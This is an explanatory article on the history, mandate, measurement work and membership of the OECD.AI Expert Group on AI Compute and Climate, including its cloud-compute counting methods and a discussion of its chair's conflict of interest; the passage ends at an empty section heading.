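# The OECD.AI Expert Group on AI Compute and Climate: founding, mandate and membership

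## How the OECD came to set up the group

The OECD.AI Expert Group on AI Compute and Climate is a panel of volunteer specialists. It advises the OECD on how much computing capacity countries have for artificial intelligence, how much they need, and how that computing affects the environment. Its members come from governments, technology companies, universities and research institutes. It began as the AI Compute Task Force, which the OECD planned in October 2020 and first convened in April 2021. Some OECD web pages now omit "climate" from the name.

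### The OECD and its committees

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental body based in Paris. It dates from 1961 and had 37 member countries in January 2021, according to Global Government Forum's *OECD audits global capacity to support government AI* (2021). Much of its work is comparing what governments do and making recommendations based on what it finds.

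The OECD (2024) described the structure of its AI bodies in the terms of reference for its expert network. The Council is the top body, where ambassadors from the member countries and the European Commission take the official decisions. Committees of government delegates under the Council cover particular fields. The Committee on Digital Economy Policy (CDEP), renamed the Digital Policy Committee in 2024, covers digital matters. One of its working parties, the Working Party on AI Governance (AIGO), covers AI. Most of AIGO's members are the officials responsible for AI policy in their countries, according to the OECD's page on the working party.

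CDEP created AIGO in early 2022, after the compute task force had begun, by giving official status to an informal expert group on national AI policies. According to the OECD's timeline, an earlier expert group that did the groundwork for the OECD's AI principles in 2018 and 2019 was also called AIGO, which can mislead anyone reading the documents in order.

The Expert Group is outside this official chain. It belongs to the OECD Network of Experts on AI (ONE AI), an informal advisory network that CDEP agreed to create in July 2019 and that first met in early 2020. Under the terms of reference, expert groups are "not official bodies of the OECD", their participants do not represent the organisation, and they cannot take official decisions or issue guidance on its behalf. The Secretariat, the OECD's permanent staff, links the experts to the governments. It coordinates each group, drafts its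 reports and presents them to AIGO and the committee.

### What "AI compute" means

AI compute is the hardware and software used to train and run AI systems, including processors, servers, storage, networking and the programs that make them work together. The Expert Group later wrote a formal definition.

AI systems that learn from data need compute at two stages. During training, developers feed a model large amounts of data and adjust it until it performs well. During inference, the finished model produces an output from new data. A translation model, for instance, is trained before its release and performs inference every time a user submits a sentence. Both stages can run in a private data centre or on machines rented from a cloud company. *OECD AI Compute Taskforce* (Strier, 2021) pointed out that AI also runs outside data centres, on phones, cameras and vehicles, which engineers call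 "the edge".

Demand for AI compute had been rising steeply. The OECD's *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* (2023), the group's first report planned around national capacity, cited estimates that the computation needed to train modern systems had grown by hundreds of thousands of times since 2012.

### From the 2019 Principles to the 2020 concept note

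In May 2019 the OECD countries adopted a Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, usually called the OECD AI Principles. It was the first intergovernmental standard on AI, and the OECD later used two of its passages to justify a group on compute. One calls on governments to promote digital infrastructure and technologies and widen access to them. The other instructs the Committee on Digital Economy Policy (CDEP) to "further develop the measurement framework for evidence-based AI policies".

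Neither passage specifically mentions computing hardware. The OECD moved from "infrastructure" to chips and data centres in October 2020, in a one-page concept note called *ONE AI Compute Task Force* (2020), which is the closest thing the group has to a founding document. ONE AI then had three working groups, on classifying AI systems, implementing trustworthy AI and identifying good national policies. The OECD proposed adding a task force alongside them with a narrower job.

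The argument for the group was that AI depends on data, algorithms and computing capacity, and that policy makers, at the OECD and elsewhere, had paid a lot of attention to the first two but had "comparatively overlooked" the third. Governments were writing and funding national AI strategies, and they could hardly do that well without knowing what computing capacity they had.

In his overview note, Strier, the NVIDIA executive who became the task force's chair, explained more fully why there was no common way to measure AI compute. One reason was the neglect that the OECD had already described. Another was that AI compute is hard to count. It is a specialised mix of hardware and software that changes quickly, and people reach it through a public cloud, a private one, a workstation or a phone. It is also used in fields as different as particle physics, vaccine development and financial trading,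 so anyone adding up a country's total has to look across many industries and several methods of delivery.

Karine Perset ran the OECD's AI Policy Observatory, the website and research programme to which ONE AI contributes. In VentureBeat's *Why the OECD wants to calculate the AI compute needs*, Perset said that countries had no help in working out what AI compute they had and what they needed, so some were making "large but not necessarily well-informed investments". By Perset's count, about 80 countries had something like a national AI strategy at the time.

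Under the one-page concept note, the task force was to help CDEP build a framework for measuring and comparing the supply of AI compute by country and region, and to organise data collection that could ideally continue over time. The results might appear as an interactive chart on the Observatory's website. The work would feed into CDEP's 2021–2022 programme on measuring the adoption of AI, in liaison with the committee's working party on measurement and, if relevant, the one on communication infrastructure. The OECD also warned that the task force would have to keep in mind how often the technology changed.

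The concept note sets out a plan for the task force, but the OECD's public papers do not show when CDEP formally approved it or whether CDEP took a separate decision to do so.

### Why the founding dates disagree

The OECD proposed the task force in October 2020, was recruiting for it in January 2021 and convened it in April 2021. Most sources that give a single founding date use one from this period, but at least one gives a date before October 2020.

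The outlying date, "early 2020", comes from a January 2021 press release by Si2, a research venture of the semiconductor industry, advertising an online workshop with Strier as a speaker. That date cannot be right for the task force, because the OECD was still describing it as a future project in October 2020. The most likely explanation is a mix-up with ONE AI, the parent network, which did start in early 2020.

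"Late 2020" is better sourced, since it comes from the OECD's own web page for the group, but the page is weak evidence. Much of its text repeats the concept note, with small changes. In October 2020 the OECD wrote that it would create the task force in "late 2020 or early 2021", while the page says the task force was created "in late 2020". The page seems to restate the earlier forecast as fact, with the second date dropped. It also lists as former co-chairs two people who stepped down in early 2022, so this version was written more than a year after the events.

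The task force was still incomplete in January 2021. That month VentureBeat described a group of up to 30 people that was "being actively assembled now" through talks with large hardware companies, and on 28 January Global Government Forum reported that the OECD was "currently recruiting members". The Si2 press release already called Strier the chair, which may be why the task force looked complete. Later that year the Atlantic Council's *Computing to win* referred to it as "recently established", which is probably why some sources date it to 2021.

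The OECD states in both of the group's reports that the group has met since April 2021, which settles when it started work. "Late 2020" is defensible only as the date of the plan.

### How "climate" entered the name

The concept note and Strier's overview are both about how much compute a country has, how it compares with other countries and whether it is enough. Neither covers the environment. The environmental work came later, and the group's name followed, though the OECD has not said when.

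The earliest dated use of "Compute and Climate" is in the OECD's *Measuring the environmental impacts of artificial intelligence compute and applications* (2022), which CDEP approved on 28 September 2022. The report's list of the group's members, dated the same month, also uses that name. The name therefore changed between January 2021, when both the OECD and outsiders still referred to a compute task force, and September 2022. Strier's overview does not narrow this range. It seems to have gone online in August 2021, but it refers to a "forthcoming" task force, so Strier must have written it before the group began to meet.

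The OECD did not explain the addition either. Its AI footprint report says the group was created to measure national AI compute capacity "and its environmental impact", as if the later remit had applied from the start. The same report does suggest a motive. Countries were increasingly asking how much energy and water large AI models used, but had no standard indicators to answer the question. The OECD also had a ready partner in the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental initiative that dates from June 2020. GPAI had published a strategy on AI and climate action in 2021, and its experts helped with the AI footprint report in 2022. That collaboration and the new name may have arrived together, though no document confirms it.

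### The merger with GPAI

GPAI had close ties to the OECD from the start. The OECD hosted GPAI's secretariat under an agreement with Canada and France, but GPAI had its own members, governing bodies and experts. The agreement was due to end in December 2023, and talks on a replacement failed. After a six-month extension, GPAI's Executive Council approved a plan to join with the OECD's AI work. GPAI (2024) set out the plan in a note of 26 June. The OECD (2024) announced the new partnership at a summit in New Delhi on 3–4 July. The partnership began with 44 countries and kept the GPAI name.

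Outside observers saw the merger mainly as a way to rescue GPAI. According to Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024), GPAI had struggled with its structure, budget and sense of mission, and the merger would address all three.

The plan mattered to the Expert Group mainly because it would merge ONE AI and GPAI's own body of experts, along with all their working groups, into a single expert community. The Secretariat would then review the structure for gaps and duplication. A footnote lists the ten groups that existed at the time: four from GPAI, on subjects such as responsible AI and data governance, and six from ONE AI, including "compute & climate". The Expert Group was therefore still listed in mid-2024, under its longer name, and entered the merger as one of the ten.

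The plan also changed how experts' work would reach governments. Before the merger, the group's reports went through AIGO to CDEP for approval. After it, a Plenary of all the partnership's members would review and approve the work, and countries outside the OECD, such as India and Senegal, would have the same say there as OECD members. The co-chairs of the expert groups would attend the Plenary as observers and sit on a Steering Group that prepares its decisions. On paper, this gave the Expert Group a more direct route to governments than before. It is less clear how this worked in practice, since the terms of reference that the OECD issued in the same month still describe the expert groups as feeding into its work through AIGO.

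The outcome of the Secretariat's review does not appear in the public record. Any decision to rename, split or close the group would most likely have come out of that review.

### What the group is called now

The OECD's website used several names for the group in 2026. A June copy of the group's page has the heading *AI Compute and the Environment*, but the text below still refers to the Expert Group on AI Compute and Climate. By September, a page headed *AI Compute* had appeared at a new address, and it referred to the "Expert Group on AI Compute". Strier's OECD profile uses the short name as a label and the long one in the biography. These copies show what was online on a given day, but the OECD may have written the text well before then.

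The best evidence that this is one group under a shorter name is that both names have been used at the same web address. The OECD's blueprint linked to a page for the Expert Group on AI Compute and Climate, and in November 2026 that address led to the *AI Compute* page. The June version of the description mentions a data-gathering exercise on the energy consumption of AI compute. The November version omits it, although the line under the heading still refers to environmental impact.

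The OECD profile of Verena Weber, an economist on its staff, assigns Weber to a group with a third name, the "Expert Group on AI Compute, Efficiency and Resilience". Weber contributed to both of the original group's reports, so this may well be another name for the same group, perhaps one that the OECD considered and did not adopt everywhere. It could also be the name of a successor, and a single profile is not enough to tell which.

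The OECD seems much more likely to have renamed the group "Expert Group on AI Compute" than to have split it, as there is no positive evidence of a split. It does not seem to have announced either change. It is also unclear how active the group still is. When GPAI's ministers met in New Delhi in February 2026, the co-chairs' summary (GPAI, 2026) listed "new live data on AI compute capacity" among the partnership's key projects but did not credit the work to any expert group.

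## What the group was asked to measure, and what has been measured since

The Expert Group first asked how much AI compute each country has, how that compares with other countries, and whether it is enough for the country's plans. Jack Clark, a former policy director at OpenAI who joined the group, compared compute to electricity and oil in an interview with VentureBeat and argued that governments would struggle to build policy around any of them without figures. Perset hoped for a single metric that economists could compare with a country's income per head or its inequality.

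In his overview note, Strier promised a tool for each question:

- a framework for measuring capacity, simple enough for officials with no training in data science
- a benchmarking tool for comparing countries, using data that the OECD could realistically collect and keep up to date
- a model for judging whether a country's capacity is sufficient for goals such as carrying out its AI plan, attracting start-ups or detecting cyberattacks

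In January 2021 the group aimed to have an initial framework by that autumn and then start gathering data. The framework took until early 2023, when the OECD published the blueprint.

### The working definition

The group first had to define AI compute. It found no standard definition, although specialists broadly agreed on the core of the concept. The group's working definition, given in the OECD's blueprint, is "one or more stacks of hardware and software" that support "specialised AI workloads and applications in an efficient manner".

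A stack is a set of hardware and software layers that work together. The definition covers more than chips because no single component can train or run a model alone. "Specialised" refers to hardware that suits AI work. The usual example is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which does many calculations at once, as deep learning requires. "Workloads and applications" covers both training and inference, on anything from a student's laptop to a supercomputer. "Efficient" distinguishes AI compute from general-purpose machines, which can often do the same work but need more time and energy.

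This description is reasonable but of little help for measurement, because it sets no threshold for "specialised" or "efficient" and so does not fix where AI compute ends and ordinary computing begins. It also gives no unit, and the OECD acknowledged that nobody had managed to define an "all-encompassing unit of AI compute". The blueprint has a separate term, "national AI compute capacity", for all the resources a country can use for AI, a wording that would also include general-purpose machines.

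### What to count

The hardest word to define in the mandate was "domestic". If an American company owns a data centre in Germany and a French firm rents it, any of the three countries might claim the capacity. Strier left the question open, and so did the OECD, which wrote in the blueprint that the answer may vary by country. One possible test is whether a country's own laws apply to the machines. Shared facilities are also hard to assign to a single country. European countries, for example, pool money and supercomputers through EuroHPC, a joint undertaking. VentureBeat described another case the group would have to settle, a deal between Google Cloud and Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, that might bring AI cloud services to Saudi businesses.

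*AI Compute Sovereignty*, a later paper from Oxford and Aalto universities, splits the problem into three: how much compute is on a country's territory, which countries' companies own the data centres, and which countries' companies supply the chips. This seems better than looking for a single definition of "domestic", because a country can have a lot of compute on its territory while foreign companies own most of the data centres. Ownership matters because the United States and China can compel their companies to hand over data stored abroad.

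Public cloud, meaning computing that anyone can rent from a commercial provider, was another problem. According to VentureBeat, the group would not consider it. The group would first count data centres and supercomputers owned by government agencies, then state-owned national clouds. Strier was less definite in the overview note. He thought cloud capacity might be difficult to assign to countries because the service is "borderless", and suggested instead tracking how far governments rely on it, through their published AI plans, their deals with providers and the AI work they intend to run there. That would have produced data on government policy but not on capacity.

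Strier also put edge devices aside for the time being, because measuring trillions of them was impractical. The omission was potentially huge, as the note cites a prediction that 80% of the world's AI compute would move to the edge within a few years. It has mattered less than that figure suggests, at least for building models, and leaving out public cloud would have been more serious. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins wrote in *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024) that private clusters and public clouds had powered most of the boom in generative AI development.

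VentureBeat reported that the group would also leave out military use but gave no reason, and Strier's note does not mention the subject. Secrecy is the obvious explanation. The exclusion is hard to apply cleanly, because government supercomputing centres often serve both academic and military users.

Finally, the group had to separate AI from other computing, because the same data centre can train a language model and run a weather forecast. The OECD found only a few estimates of AI's share. Google put machine learning at less than 15% of its energy use in 2019–21. A large cloud provider, which asked not to be named, estimated that its business customers spent 7–10% of their computing budgets on AI, split about equally between training and inference. The first figure measures energy and the second spending. Both predate the surge in generative AI, so the shares are probably much higher now.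 The cloud provider also estimated that about 40% of the AI spending went on platforms with ordinary processors, which a count of specialised chips would miss.

### Why a list of supercomputers is not enough

The blueprint uses the Top500 as a worked example of how much depends on the choice of measure. The Top500 is a twice-yearly list of the world's fastest supercomputers, most of them scientific machines. Its organisers rank them with a benchmark called Linpack, which tests how fast a computer solves a set of linear equations.

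In November 2022 China had 162 of the 500 machines on the list, or 32%, and the United States had 127, or 25%. However, the United States had 44% of the total measured performance, Japan had 13% with only 31 machines, and China had 11%. The average American computer on the list was therefore about five times as powerful as the average Chinese one.

The number of machines is a bad measure of capacity because it counts a small supercomputer the same as a giant one. Adding up the machines' performance is better, but users cannot spread one job across several separate supercomputers, so ten small machines are no substitute for one that is ten times as fast.

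Both measures also share the list's weaknesses. Owners choose whether to submit a machine. Linpack does not test AI work, and the list does not show which computers are equipped for it. The list ranks mostly scientific machines, so it is a poor guide to private clusters and commercial clouds. The OECD therefore called the performance totals a "preliminary and directional proxy".

Strier had suggested some ways around this. The group could sort systems into broad performance classes, which would be easy for officials to understand but less precise. It could also combine several inputs into an index, or encourage new kinds of submission to MLPerf, a benchmark that tests how fast machines train and run AI models.

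### What the blueprint contains

The OECD organised the blueprint around three dimensions. Capacity is the supply of AI compute and the demand for it, now and in future. Effectiveness is whether people can use it well, which depends on skills, laws, research and the cost of access. Resilience covers security, ownership, supply chains and environmental sustainability. A country with plenty of machines could still do badly on effectiveness, for instance if few people know how to run them or researchers cannot afford to use them.

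The OECD also listed possible indicators, such as how heavily existing clusters are used, who owns a country's data centres and what an hour of cloud computing costs. It warned that much of this information might be commercially sensitive or unavailable at national level.

On whether a country has enough compute, the blueprint mostly lists further questions: which sectors need it, for which applications, and how that might change. It has no formula or model for calculating the answer, partly because "enough" depends on the goal. Under what the OECD calls a "scale-up" policy, a country invests in a few large systems to train the most advanced models. Under a "scale-out" policy, it buys many smaller ones so that more people can use them, as Thailand and Indonesia have done for their universities.

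Most of the data on demand for AI compute covered training, although inference typically uses more compute over a system's life because it happens far more often.

### The environmental mandate

The group's mandate later expanded to include measuring AI's environmental impacts. In its AI footprint report, the OECD separates direct impacts from indirect ones. Direct impacts come from producing, transporting, operating and disposing of the hardware. They are mostly negative and include the use of energy, water and raw materials. Indirect impacts come from what people do with AI, and can be positive or negative. One AI system may cut emissions by helping to balance an electricity grid, while another may encourage people to consume more.

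The OECD identified five gaps in measurement:

1. There are no agreed terms, indicators or reporting requirements.
2. Governments and companies collect too little environmental data, whether on countries, firms or individual AI models.
3. It is difficult to separate AI's impacts from those of computing in general.
4. Researchers need to look beyond the energy and emissions of running the machines, to manufacturing, transport, disposal, water and biodiversity.
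5. Experts from advanced economies do most of the analysis, although the OECD expected emerging economies to suffer disproportionately from the harm.

The main figures in the AI footprint report's summary came from other organisations, including Google's 15% and the International Energy Agency's estimate that data centres' electricity use had stayed at around 1% of global demand. So the report, like the blueprint, was mostly a plan for measurement.

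### Counting cloud regions

The OECD's first systematic measurements covered public cloud compute, which VentureBeat had said the group would ignore. *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence* (Lehdonvirta, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a working paper by Oxford researchers and the OECD, sets out a method that counts only public cloud.

The OECD explained its focus on public cloud in *The geography of AI compute*, an article about the paper. Small firms, universities and public agencies can all rent public cloud, and it is central to generative AI. It is also easier to measure, because operators of private clusters and government facilities often publish little data. This focus nearly reverses the 2021 plan, which would have started with government machines.

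Researchers go through the websites and customer interfaces of nine large providers, which together account for more than 70% of global spending on public cloud. They list each provider's cloud regions, record which types of AI chip customers can rent there, and add up the results by country. Location alone determines what counts as "domestic", so a region in Ireland counts as Irish even if an American company owns it.

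A pilot in October 2023 covered six providers: Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. Researchers found 187 cloud regions in 39 economies, 101 of them in OECD countries. They looked for five Nvidia GPUs and found three: the V100 (2017), the A100 (2020) and the H100 (2023). Worldwide, 101 regions had at least one of these GPUs, which matches the OECD count only by coincidence. The researchers treated the A100 and H100 as suitable for training advanced AI models and the V100 as more suitable for running them.

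On that basis, 13 OECD countries had public cloud compute for both training and deployment. Chile, Mexico, Switzerland and Turkey had it for deployment only, and the other 21 members had none. Some of those 21, including Spain and Poland, hosted cloud regions that lacked the chips in the survey. The pilot left out the AI chips that Google designs for itself, so it would have counted a region with only those chips as having no compute.

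The results for the United States and China resemble the Top500 example:

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Top500 supercomputers, November 2022 | 127 | 162 |
| Share of Top500 performance, November 2022 | 44% | 11% |
| Cloud regions with GPUs, October 2023 | 22 | 27 |
| Cloud regions with A100s, October 2023 | 18 | 9 |
| Cloud regions with H100s, October 2023 | 8 | 0 |

China leads the United States on a simple count but trails it on any measure that reflects computing power. This is partly because American export controls blocked sales of the newer chips to China. Recording the type of chip therefore fixes some of the problems with counting supercomputers.

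It doesn't fix the main problem, which is that the method shows which chips are present but not how many, so a region with a handful of A100s looks the same as one with thousands. Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed ten experts, three of them from large cloud companies, and none could or would give numbers, which the companies treat as highly confidential. The interviewees generally agreed that American regions probably had more of any given chip than regions elsewhere. If they were right, the real gap is wider than the table suggests.

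### The current data and the OECD.AI Index

The OECD has since automated the count for its OECD.AI website. Software queries seven providers and records the chips in each "availability zone", a subdivision of a cloud region that contains one or more data centres. The OECD sorts the chips into four tiers:

- Tier 1 chips can train models, fine-tune them (adjust an existing model for a new purpose) and run them.
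- Tier 2 chips can fine-tune and run models.
- Tier 3 chips can only run them.
- Tier 4 chips are no use for AI.

Each zone takes the tier of its best chip. The new version clearly improves on the pilot by including chips designed by Google and Amazon, but it still has no quantities. The percentages also need careful interpretation because the OECD calculates each tier as a share of a country's own zones. A country with a single zone and a single type of Tier 1 chip would score 100% for Tier 1. Comparisons with 2023 are risky because the list of providers has changed, and Huawei, which was in the pilot, is not yet in the new data.

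The cloud count was also meant to supply data for the OECD.AI Index, which the OECD (2026) published in February 2026. The index measures national AI capabilities in areas including infrastructure, using both existing indicators from the OECD's AI website and new ones. It probably includes a compute indicator based on cloud regions, but the OECD's short description does not confirm this.

### Which questions have an answer

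None of the three questions has a full answer. The OECD has made the most progress on how countries compare, because it can now sort them by the best AI chips available in their public clouds. This can help a government judge whether its researchers could train a model on machines within its borders, but it does not rank countries by capacity.

It is still unknown how much AI compute a country has, even in public cloud alone, and the count excludes private clusters and government machines. Even less is known about whether a country has enough, since answering that requires both a figure for supply and an estimate of need. The sufficiency model that Strier promised does not appear to exist.

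The OECD's compute data do not yet include energy measurements, although the group's web page once mentioned a data-gathering exercise. The OECD's notes on the current data list energy use and data-centre capacity as future additions. Capacity figures could also help estimate the missing chip numbers, since a data centre's power supply limits how many chips it can run.

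## The co-chairs and members

At least six people have co-chaired the Expert Group. Keith Strier, then an executive at the chip designer NVIDIA, led it from its first meetings in April 2021. The other five became co-chairs later.

### The co-chairs

In the October 2020 concept note, the OECD planned for two or more co-chairs. It wrote that Strier had "indicated interest" and that it would look for someone with complementary expertise to serve alongside him. The search seems to have taken a year. Strier probably led the group alone for its first six months, since he signed his overview note as "Chair" and the next two co-chairs started in October 2021.

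The table combines the dates in the group's two reports. For the last three co-chairs, the reports show only who was in office at the time of writing.

| Co-chair | Post | Known term |
|---|---|---|
| Keith Strier | Vice President of Worldwide AI Initiatives, NVIDIA | From April 2021 |
| Sana Khareghani | Head of the UK Office for AI | October 2021 to early 2022 |
| Satoshi Matsuoka | Director of the RIKEN Center for Computational Science, Japan | October 2021 to early 2022 |
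| Jack Clark | Co-founder of Anthropic | In office by September 2022 |
| Jennifer Tyldesley | Deputy Director of Economic Security, UK digital ministry | In office by September 2022, replaced by February 2023 |
| Tamsin Heath | Deputy Director of Economic Security, UK digital ministry | In office by February 2023 |

Clark started as an ordinary member. He had recently left OpenAI when VentureBeat announced his membership in January 2021, and he had co-founded Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, by the time he became a co-chair. Tyldesley and Heath successively held the same government job, so the co-chair position probably came with that job.

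The changes in early 2022 shifted the balance towards industry. Khareghani and Matsuoka both worked in the public sector, so for a few months Strier was the only co-chair from a company. By September 2022 two of the three co-chairs worked for AI companies, and this was still true when the OECD published the blueprint. Three other members supported the co-chairs: Jonathan Frankle of the start-up MosaicML, Arti Garg of Hewlett Packard Enterprise and David Kanter of MLCommons, the consortium that runs the MLPerf benchmark.

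Under the OECD's *Guidelines for ONE AI members* (July 2024), the Secretariat nominates co-chairs and consults member countries and experts "as appropriate". Co-chairs should have the profiles that best suit the group's objectives. These rules may not describe how the OECD chose Strier in 2020.

### Who chairs the group now

Strier left NVIDIA in September 2024 to become senior vice president of global AI markets at AMD, a rival chip company. His new job also involves governments, since it covers "strategic AI engagements" in both the public and private sectors.

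He may still co-chair the group. In December 2026 his profile on the OECD website gave his AMD title and described him as a current co-chair. Someone must have updated the title after he changed jobs, but the biography below it uses the group's old name and could be several years old. AMD's company biography, *More About Keith*, calls him the "founding co-chair", which would be true even if he has stepped down. The overview on the OECD page for the group names no chair, and it is unclear whether Clark and Heath still serve.

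The OECD has continued to add experts on compute. Its *Diego Duichi* profile lists Duichi, a former head of AI policy at the UK Treasury who is now at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, as a member of the "Expert Group on AI Compute, Efficiency and Resilience". The profile mentions the UK's AI Security Institute, which took that name in February 2025, so the OECD must have published this version after that. The *Arti Garg* profile lists Garg, who belonged to the original group, as a member of the group with the longer name. This makes it a little more likely that the OECD renamed the group or moved its members to a successor.

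### The 61 names on the 2023 list

In January 2021 the plan was for a group of up to 30 people. By February 2023 it had roughly doubled that. An annex to the blueprint lists the group's "co-chairs, members and observers" without giving totals, but counting the names gives 61:

| OECD's label | People | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Delegations of 14 countries | 25 | Manish Parashar, US National Science Foundation; Ott Velsberg, chief data officer at Estonia's economy ministry |
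| Business | 16 | Jayne Stancavage, Intel; Lila Tretikov, Microsoft |
| Civil society and academia | 12 | Lennart Heim, Centre for the Governance of AI; Maria Jose Escobar Silva, Universidad Técnica Federico Santa María |
| OECD Secretariat | 7 | Karine Perset; Celine Caira |
| OECD consultant | 1 | Johannes Leon Kirnberger, an expert on AI and climate |

The total overstates the number of active members because it includes OECD staff and observers, whom the OECD did not mark as such. Without the Secretariat and the consultant, there are 53 people, still far more than planned.

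The OECD also seems to have added names without removing any. All 55 people it listed in September 2022 were still listed five months later. The six additions were Heath, Landon Davidson (a second NVIDIA employee), a Greek researcher and three people with a connection to the environment: Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face, Cyrus Hodes of the World Climate Tech Summit and Sally Radwan of the UN Environment Programme. Luccioni and Hodes probably joined because the OECD had already consulted them for the AI footprint report.

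Nine of the 16 business members worked for companies that sell chips, servers or cloud computing: NVIDIA, Intel, Amazon, Microsoft, IBM, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Lenovo and Atos. Most of the rest came from smaller firms or from consultancies such as PwC.

### Where the labels mislead

The OECD's categories only roughly indicate who people worked for. "Civil society and academia" includes Radwan, who worked for a UN agency; Luccioni, who worked for a company; and Frankle, who was both a Harvard professor and MosaicML's chief scientist.

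The national delegations were not purely governmental either. One of Germany's four members, Nicole Formica-Schiller, sat on the board of the German AI Association, an industry body. Three others had left the posts the OECD listed for them: Khareghani and Tyldesley in the British delegation, and Lynne Parker, a former US deputy chief technology officer, in the American one. That leaves at most 21 of the 25 delegates who were serving officials or staff of public bodies.

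Suzette Kent, formerly the US government's chief information officer, had left government and had an advisory firm by 2022. The OECD listed her under "United States" in September 2022 and under "Business" in February 2023, with the same job title both times.

At least one member labelled as business had a public role. Pascal Bouvry ran LuxProvide, which the OECD's *Pascal Bouvry* profile describes as Luxembourg's national supercomputing centre. These errors partly cancel out, and national delegations were still the largest bloc, followed by business.

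### Whom the OECD had hoped to invite

The concept note named 21 organisations and projects as examples of those the Secretariat would invite. Eleven of them had someone on the February 2023 list, if Hewlett Packard Enterprise counts as HP and MLCommons as MLPerf.

| Kind of invitee | On the 2023 list | Not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Public bodies | US National Science Foundation | European Commission |
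| Chip companies | NVIDIA, Intel | AMD |
| Cloud providers | Amazon, Microsoft | Google, Oracle |
| Equipment makers | HP, IBM | Dell |
| Data-centre operators | none | Basefarm, Cyxtera, CenturyLink |
| Consultancies | Atos, PwC | Accenture |
| Universities | Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology | none |
| Other experts on computing | MLPerf | OpenAI |

The OECD gave these names only as examples and may never have approached some of the missing companies, so a company's absence does not mean that it refused. According to VentureBeat, the OECD did talk to AMD and the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC, neither of which is on the list.

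Google was outside the group, but the OECD consulted David Patterson of Google and three employees of Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, for the AI footprint report. OpenAI's absence probably mattered less at first, because Clark knew the company well.

AMD's absence is more awkward because the company competes directly with NVIDIA in GPUs. The group had two people from NVIDIA, the dominant supplier, including a co-chair, but nobody from AMD. The absence of all three data-centre operators was also a loss, since the group wanted to measure capacity and energy use, although the cloud companies on the list run their own data centres.

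### Which governments were missing

Of the 14 countries with delegations, all but Brazil and Singapore were among the OECD's 38 members. The most notable absences were France, Korea and Canada. France had the fifth-largest number of supercomputers on the November 2022 Top500 list. Korea had launched a billion-dollar AI semiconductor programme in 2020, which the OECD described in the blueprint. Canada had no government delegate, but Ghilaine Roquet of the Digital Research Alliance of Canada and Garth Gibson, a former head of Toronto's Vector Institute, were listed under civil society and academia.

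The European Commission's absence is the most surprising because the OECD had said it intended to invite the Commission. Eric Badiqué, an adviser at the Commission, did contribute to the AI footprint report, but as a member of GPAI's project on AI and the environment.

The group also had too few delegates from the governments of poorer countries. Brazil, Colombia and Mexico had five between them, and African governments had none. This was a weakness because the group aimed to study the compute divide between advanced and emerging economies. The OECD's complaint about the dominance of experts from advanced economies also applied to this group.

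An OECD member government without a delegate in the group could still influence its reports, because CDEP had to approve them, but it had less say in what the group chose to study.

### Strier's conflict of interest

While he led the group, Strier was "responsible for commercial business and strategic partnerships (AI Nations) with foreign governments" at NVIDIA, according to a speaker biography for an OECD event. AMD later credited him with building NVIDIA's "sovereign AI business", meaning its work with countries that want AI systems under their own control. He was therefore helping to advise governments on compute investment while NVIDIA hoped to sell them the hardware.

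This was a conflict of interest even if he never acted on it, and there is no evidence that he did. The OECD disclosed his employer, and both of the group's reports give his NVIDIA title, "Vice President of Worldwide AI Initiatives". But readers would have needed to find the event biography to learn that the job included government sales.

The conflict could have affected the group's work in several ways, most basically through the premise that governments had neglected compute and needed to plan for it. This premise may well have been correct, but it also helps a company that sells compute. In his overview note, Strier wrote that governments were already allocating "billions to hundreds of billions per country" to their AI strategies and that success might become a defining factor in a country's growth.

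The initial plan to count government machines and national clouds first was also close to his work at NVIDIA, where his customers were governments. A published ranking based on that count would have pressured low-ranked governments to buy more. The group never produced one, and the OECD later counted commercial clouds instead.

Nobody seems to have published a criticism of the arrangement. VentureBeat and Global Government Forum both mentioned Strier's job at NVIDIA in January 2021 without raising the issue. The closest is *Computation as a National Resource*, an item about the launch in The Batch, a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI. It points out that governments like to improve their standard metrics, and that companies selling processing power have an incentive to encourage them to do so by investing in infrastructure. But it welcomes this, saying "we're all for it"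 if the result is more resources for AI researchers.

### The case for the arrangement

The best argument for involving NVIDIA is that outsiders know too little about the market. The OECD explained in the blueprint that a few hardware, software and cloud companies dominate it, and that some of them treat data on supply and demand as commercial secrets. Without these companies, officials would probably have made more mistakes in trying to define AI compute.

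Including the companies may not have given the OECD much data, because the number of AI chips in each country is still unknown. The need for expertise is a better argument for making Strier a member than for making him a co-chair, since Stancavage could contribute Intel's knowledge without leading the group.

There were some safeguards. A government official served as co-chair alongside Strier from October 2021, except during any gap between Khareghani's and Tyldesley's terms. The Secretariat drafted the reports, and CDEP approved them. According to his AMD biography, Strier "led the development" of the blueprint, while the OECD credits Caira with leading the work and the drafting. Both accounts could be true if Strier set the direction and Caira's team wrote the text, but in the OECD's account Strier had less control over the text.

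Government approval was probably the strongest of these protections, because officials could object to a recommendation that served one company. They would have found it harder to notice bias in the group's choice of questions, especially as most of them knew little about compute.

The blueprint does not read like a sales document, because it sets no target for how much compute a country should buy and discusses small systems and cloud services as well as large national machines. This is only partly reassuring, since NVIDIA sells chips for all of these. The passage that best fits Strier's work on sovereign AI is cautious. It says that, depending on a country's needs and security priorities, "attention to domestically owned compute capacity could be warranted".

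NVIDIA more likely benefited from the access and status the role gave Strier. Co-chairing the group put him in contact with officials from 14 countries, some of whom may have influenced what their governments bought. It also gave him an OECD title, which both the event biography and AMD's biography list among his credentials.

A smaller case involved Frankle, the chief scientist of MosaicML. While he was supporting the group, the OECD used the summary of its AI footprint report to present MosaicML's work on training neural networks up to seven times faster as an example of good practice. MosaicML itself was the source. The report names Frankle's employer in the acknowledgements but does not mention the connection beside the example.

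If Strier is still a co-chair, his move to AMD did not remove the conflict of interest, because his job is now to expand another chip company's dealings with governments.

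## How the group worked and how its reports were approved

The Expert Group met by video call. Its members debated definitions and indicators, suggested sources and commented on drafts. The Secretariat wrote the two reports and submitted them through AIGO to CDEP, whose government delegates approved them. The second report was published 22 months after the group's first meeting.

### Meetings and the scoping note

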